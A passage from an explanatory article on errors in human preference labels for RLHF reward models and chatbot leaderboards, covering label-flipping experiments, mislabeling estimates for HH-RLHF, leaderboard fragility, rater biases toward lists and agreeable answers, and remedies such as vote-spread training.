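The original labels also contain errors, which Wu estimates at 10% to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. But if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, two sets of labels with 15% errors each would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement of 63% implies an error rate of about 25%.

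If 25% of labels are already wrong, flipping 10% of all labels raises the error rate to 30% rather than 35%, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. The reward margin would then have halved at total error rates of about 33% for DeBERTa and 41% for Gemma.

Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If 25% of the labels are wrong in ways unrelated to the model's mistakes, a true loss of 1.8 points shows up as 0.9.

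#### Close pairs and clear pairs

In another experiment, Wu flipped all the labels on either the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-margin labels nearly eliminated the margin in both models, and DeBERTa reversed its order on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the large-margin labels left the margin largely intact, with 23% of test pairs reversed.

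The formula for leans would suggest the opposite. If raters favor one answer only 55% of the time, a reversed label is almost as likely as the original and should do little harm, while reversing a clear preference should do more. Wu argues that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, but the result needs repeating on other data. The result also overstates the harm from ordinary inconsistency, because a rater who cannot decide between two close answers will pick the less favored one only about half the time.

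#### Picking the best of 64 answers

To test whether flipped labels lead to worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, Wu took the answer that each reward model scored highest and graded it with a "gold" reward model trained on the original labels. With the original labels, picking from 64 answers raised the grade by 0.335 over a random choice. With half the labels flipped, the grade effectively didn't improve, even though the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew.

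Both results at 50% were inevitable. Labels that are wrong half the time are random, so a model can't learn anything from them. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, so picks from a larger set will score higher on average even when the scores are random.

The experiment also can't show whether people would have liked the picks. The gold model learned from the same dataset as the models it graded, so it probably shares any errors that are common in the original labels. A bias toward longer answers may be one of those errors. DeBERTa relied more on length when the labels were less informative. The correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.16 when it trained on the original labels and 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped.

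### Whether 39% of the labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of the errors already in HH-RLHF, flagging 125,334 of 321,600 items (39%) as possibly mislabeled.

They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's prediction. The classifier normally learns from one part of the data and predicts the labels in another, so it has not seen the labels being checked. Cleanlab calculates the classifier's usual confidence for each type of label. It flags an item if the classifier's confidence in a label other than the recorded one is at least the usual level for that label. A flag means that the classifier and the recorded label disagree, and either could be wrong.

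The number of items is exactly twice the number of training comparisons, so the researchers seem to have split each comparison into two separate answers, one labeled good and one labeled bad. If so, Cleanlab could also flag correct choices. When a rater rightly picks the less bad of two poor answers, a classifier given only that answer could reasonably predict "bad", which contradicts the "good" label.

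The results for other datasets fit this explanation:

| Dataset | Original label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in one answer | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Score for one answer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Score for one answer | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two answers | 39.0% |
| SHP | Preference between two Reddit comments | 47.8% |

We can also test the 39% figure directly. If 39% of labels were wrong, meaning that they went against the answer most raters would choose, a perfect predictor would match only 61% of labels. This is the noise ceiling, and two independent labels of the same pair could not agree more often than that on average. They would agree 61% of the time only if raters were unanimous on 22% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. If every pair had the same 39% error rate, they would agree just 52% of the time (0.61² + 0.39²).

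Researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which is above this limit of 61%, but the difference is within the margin of error. Wu's participants matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is below the limit. The accuracy of reward models is better evidence. Two models in the previous section correctly predicted 71% and 72% of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and DeBERTa reached about 67% on the whole dataset. These results would not be possible if 39% of the test labels went against the favored answer, so the true share is probably no more than a third.

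This limit does not apply to mistakes that most raters make, because those are easy to predict.

### How random errors affect win rates

Random errors pull the result of a vote toward 50%. If a share s of votes goes to the answer the voter did not actually prefer, then:

observed win rate = 50% + (1 − 2s) × (true win rate − 50%)

If 20% of votes are flipped, a model that people truly prefer 60% of the time wins only 56% of the votes. A 20% error rate is plausible, since it would produce the 68% match rate found in the three-day retest.

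Smaller gaps take many more votes to detect. For an 80% chance of showing that a model's win rate differs from 50%, researchers need about 190 votes if the observed rate is 60%, but about 540 if it is 56%. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so reducing the gap from 10 points to 6 requires 2.8 times as many votes (1/0.6² = 2.8).

Careless voters who choose at random do half as much damage per vote as voters who always pick the wrong answer, because half of random votes are right by chance. Having 40% of votes cast at random therefore has the same effect as flipping 20% of them.

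If the error rate is the same for all models, rating errors narrow the gaps between them without changing their true order. But narrower gaps make it easier for chance to change the published order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

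### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Testing every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirmed every change they report, although removing fewer votes might sometimes have been enough.

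| Ranking | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 votes | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 games | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 votes | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 votes | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 votes | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 votes | 2.7% |

In both of the Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a loss lowers a score more when a win was more likely. Removing the two losses moved that version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite order, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

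These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change which model ranked first. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which is unsurprising for two versions of GPT-4.

It also does not show that the voters were careless. Basketball scores contain no rating errors, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 decided which team came first. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench compared only six models, which differed widely in quality.

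Arena also publishes a ranking that counts models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, but this did not fully solve the problem. In some of the rankings the researchers tested this way, a model was alone in first place until they removed a small share of the votes.

### Errors that raters share

Collecting more ratings reduces random errors, but it does not correct errors that most raters make. We can think of one rater's score as the sum of three parts:

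score = quality + shared error + individual error

Averaging nine raters' scores cuts the variance of their individual errors to a ninth but leaves their shared error unchanged. A majority vote can magnify the shared error. If two answers are equally good but each rater has a 60% chance of picking the one with a bulleted list, a majority of nine will pick it 73% of the time.

#### A liking for lists and bold text

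Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the winning and losing answers in 49,865 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena:

| Feature | Winning answers | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |

This does not prove that people liked the formatting itself, because better models may use more lists, or lists may suit the questions on which an answer can be clearly better. To separate format from content, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers for each formatting feature, and the answers in each pair were identical except for that feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time. They tested only language models this way, so we do not know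 how people would have chosen.

Even a small number of consistently biased labels can have a large effect. A reward model trained on comparisons without any lists preferred the list version in 51% of test pairs. Adding a set of pairs in which the answer with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. By contrast, Wu's 10% of random flips lowered accuracy by less than a point. The two results measure different things, and the added pairs had an unusually strong effect because nothing else in the data contradicted them. But random flips partly cancel out, unlike labels that all favor lists.

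Removing every pair with a list or bold text discarded 57% of the training data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method was to train the model to produce two scores, one for quality and one that captured the effect of formatting, and then use only the quality score. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with accuracy on the difficult comparisons at 72.8%. But this method works only for biases that developers already know about and can measure.

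#### A liking for agreeable answers

Raters may also favor answers that agree with the user. In 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, answers that matched the user's beliefs were somewhat more likely to win, with other features held equal. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive of the 23 features examined, though no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

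Crowdworkers have also compared answers that correct a user's false belief with answers that convincingly agree with it. The test used 266 misconceptions, and five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so the test may understate how much an agreeable answer appeals to someone who does.

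For factual questions, letting raters look things up would help more than adding raters, because a larger panel helps only with misconceptions that most of its members recognize as false.

### Comparing the remedies

The costs below use the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons at $0.50 each.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels per pair | $10,000 | Reduces random error |
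| Repeating 5% of pairs | $250 | Measures random error but does not reduce it |
| Keeping only strong preferences | None, but wastes paid labels | Removes many uncertain choices |
| Training on the spread of votes | $10,000 for three votes per pair; none if they already exist | Keeps information about close pairs |
| Filtering or weighting raters | Enough repeats or shared pairs to assess each rater | Reduces error if some raters are much worse than others |

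None of these corrects an error that most raters share.

#### Several labels and repeated items

Extra labels are most useful in a test set, where taking a majority vote reduces random error and makes it easier to see how good a reward model is.

For ranking models, money is better spent on votes on new prompts than on second votes on old ones. Both reduce the random error in the voting, but votes on new prompts also reduce the chance that the result depends on an unusual set of prompts.

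Researchers can estimate the error rate from repeated items and correct for it. If 20% of votes are flipped, an observed win rate of 56% implies a true rate of 60%. The correction widens the margin of error along with the gap between the models, so noisy ratings still require more votes. It also assumes that people had a firm preference on every pair and made random mistakes, which repeated items alone cannot establish.

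#### Keeping only strong preferences

Pairs on which everyone agrees have cleaner labels, but a reward model also needs harder examples. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summary data. One set had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one had a mix of agreement levels, and one was random. The mixed set produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set the least accurate.

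The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
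| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on high-agreement pairs gave the best match on factual consistency, perhaps because raters readily agree about obvious errors, while training on mixed pairs gave the best match on coherence and relevance. The mixed set's lead in accuracy is weaker evidence in its favor than it appears, because the test pairs were a random sample that also contained a mix of agreement levels.

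Gooding and Mansoor selected pairs by how much raters agreed, which differs from how strongly one rater prefers an answer. The best evidence on strength of preference is OpenAI's finding that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including.

Developers can use how strongly raters say they prefer an answer without discarding any ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing methods. One requires a larger score difference between the two answers when the preference is stronger, another gives strong preferences more weight, and a third treats each level as a probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". Developers choose these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate from the data how large a score difference corresponds to each level. They report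 that their method matched or outperformed the older ones, and that about 85% of its predictions were within one level of the rater's choice.

#### Training on the spread of votes

The probability method also works with votes from several people. If q is the share of votes for answer A, and p is the reward model's probability that A wins, the penalty is:

penalty = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

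The penalty is lowest when p equals q. If three of four people choose A, the model learns to give A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. Training on the majority label would instead treat A as certain to win and keep pushing the scores apart.

This requires no special training method. The penalties for four separate training examples, three labeled A and one labeled B, add up to exactly four times the same penalty. A developer who already has several votes per pair can therefore preserve the spread of votes by training on each vote separately.

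But the reward model still gives each answer a single score, so it cannot serve both raters like Ana and raters like Ben. Serving both requires a model that also receives information about who is asking.

#### Filtering raters and losing minority views

Little evidence supports filtering, and it did not improve the reward model in OpenAI's summary project. It works better against a few raters who click at random than against inconsistency that all raters share, as in the two-week retest.

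Filtering raters by agreement can also remove people who are perfectly consistent. Suppose 80 of 100 raters always prefer short answers and 20 always prefer long ones. Each person in the majority agrees with about 80% of the other raters, and each person in the minority with about 19%. A rule that excludes anyone below 50% removes the whole minority. Agreement then rises to 100%, and the win rate of short answers rises from 80% to 100%, although nobody made a mistake. Giving less weight to people who often dissent has a similar but milder effect.

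The method of Pan and colleagues could discard individual labels that reflect real minority preferences. It leaves out labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar answers, and uses Cleanlab's estimate of the noise to set the share it leaves out. On HH-RLHF, that would be 39% of the data. In tests on three other datasets, the method reduced prediction error more than earlier methods did. But the researchers created the noise in those tests by flipping labels, so the results could not show whether the method also discards real minority preferences.

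Filtering by test-retest reliability would keep all 100 raters in the example, because each of them repeats every choice, but it would remove people whose preferences are real but weak. It can also change the outcome if consistency is correlated with particular opinions. That seemed to be the case in the harm ratings, where filtering reversed some majority verdicts.
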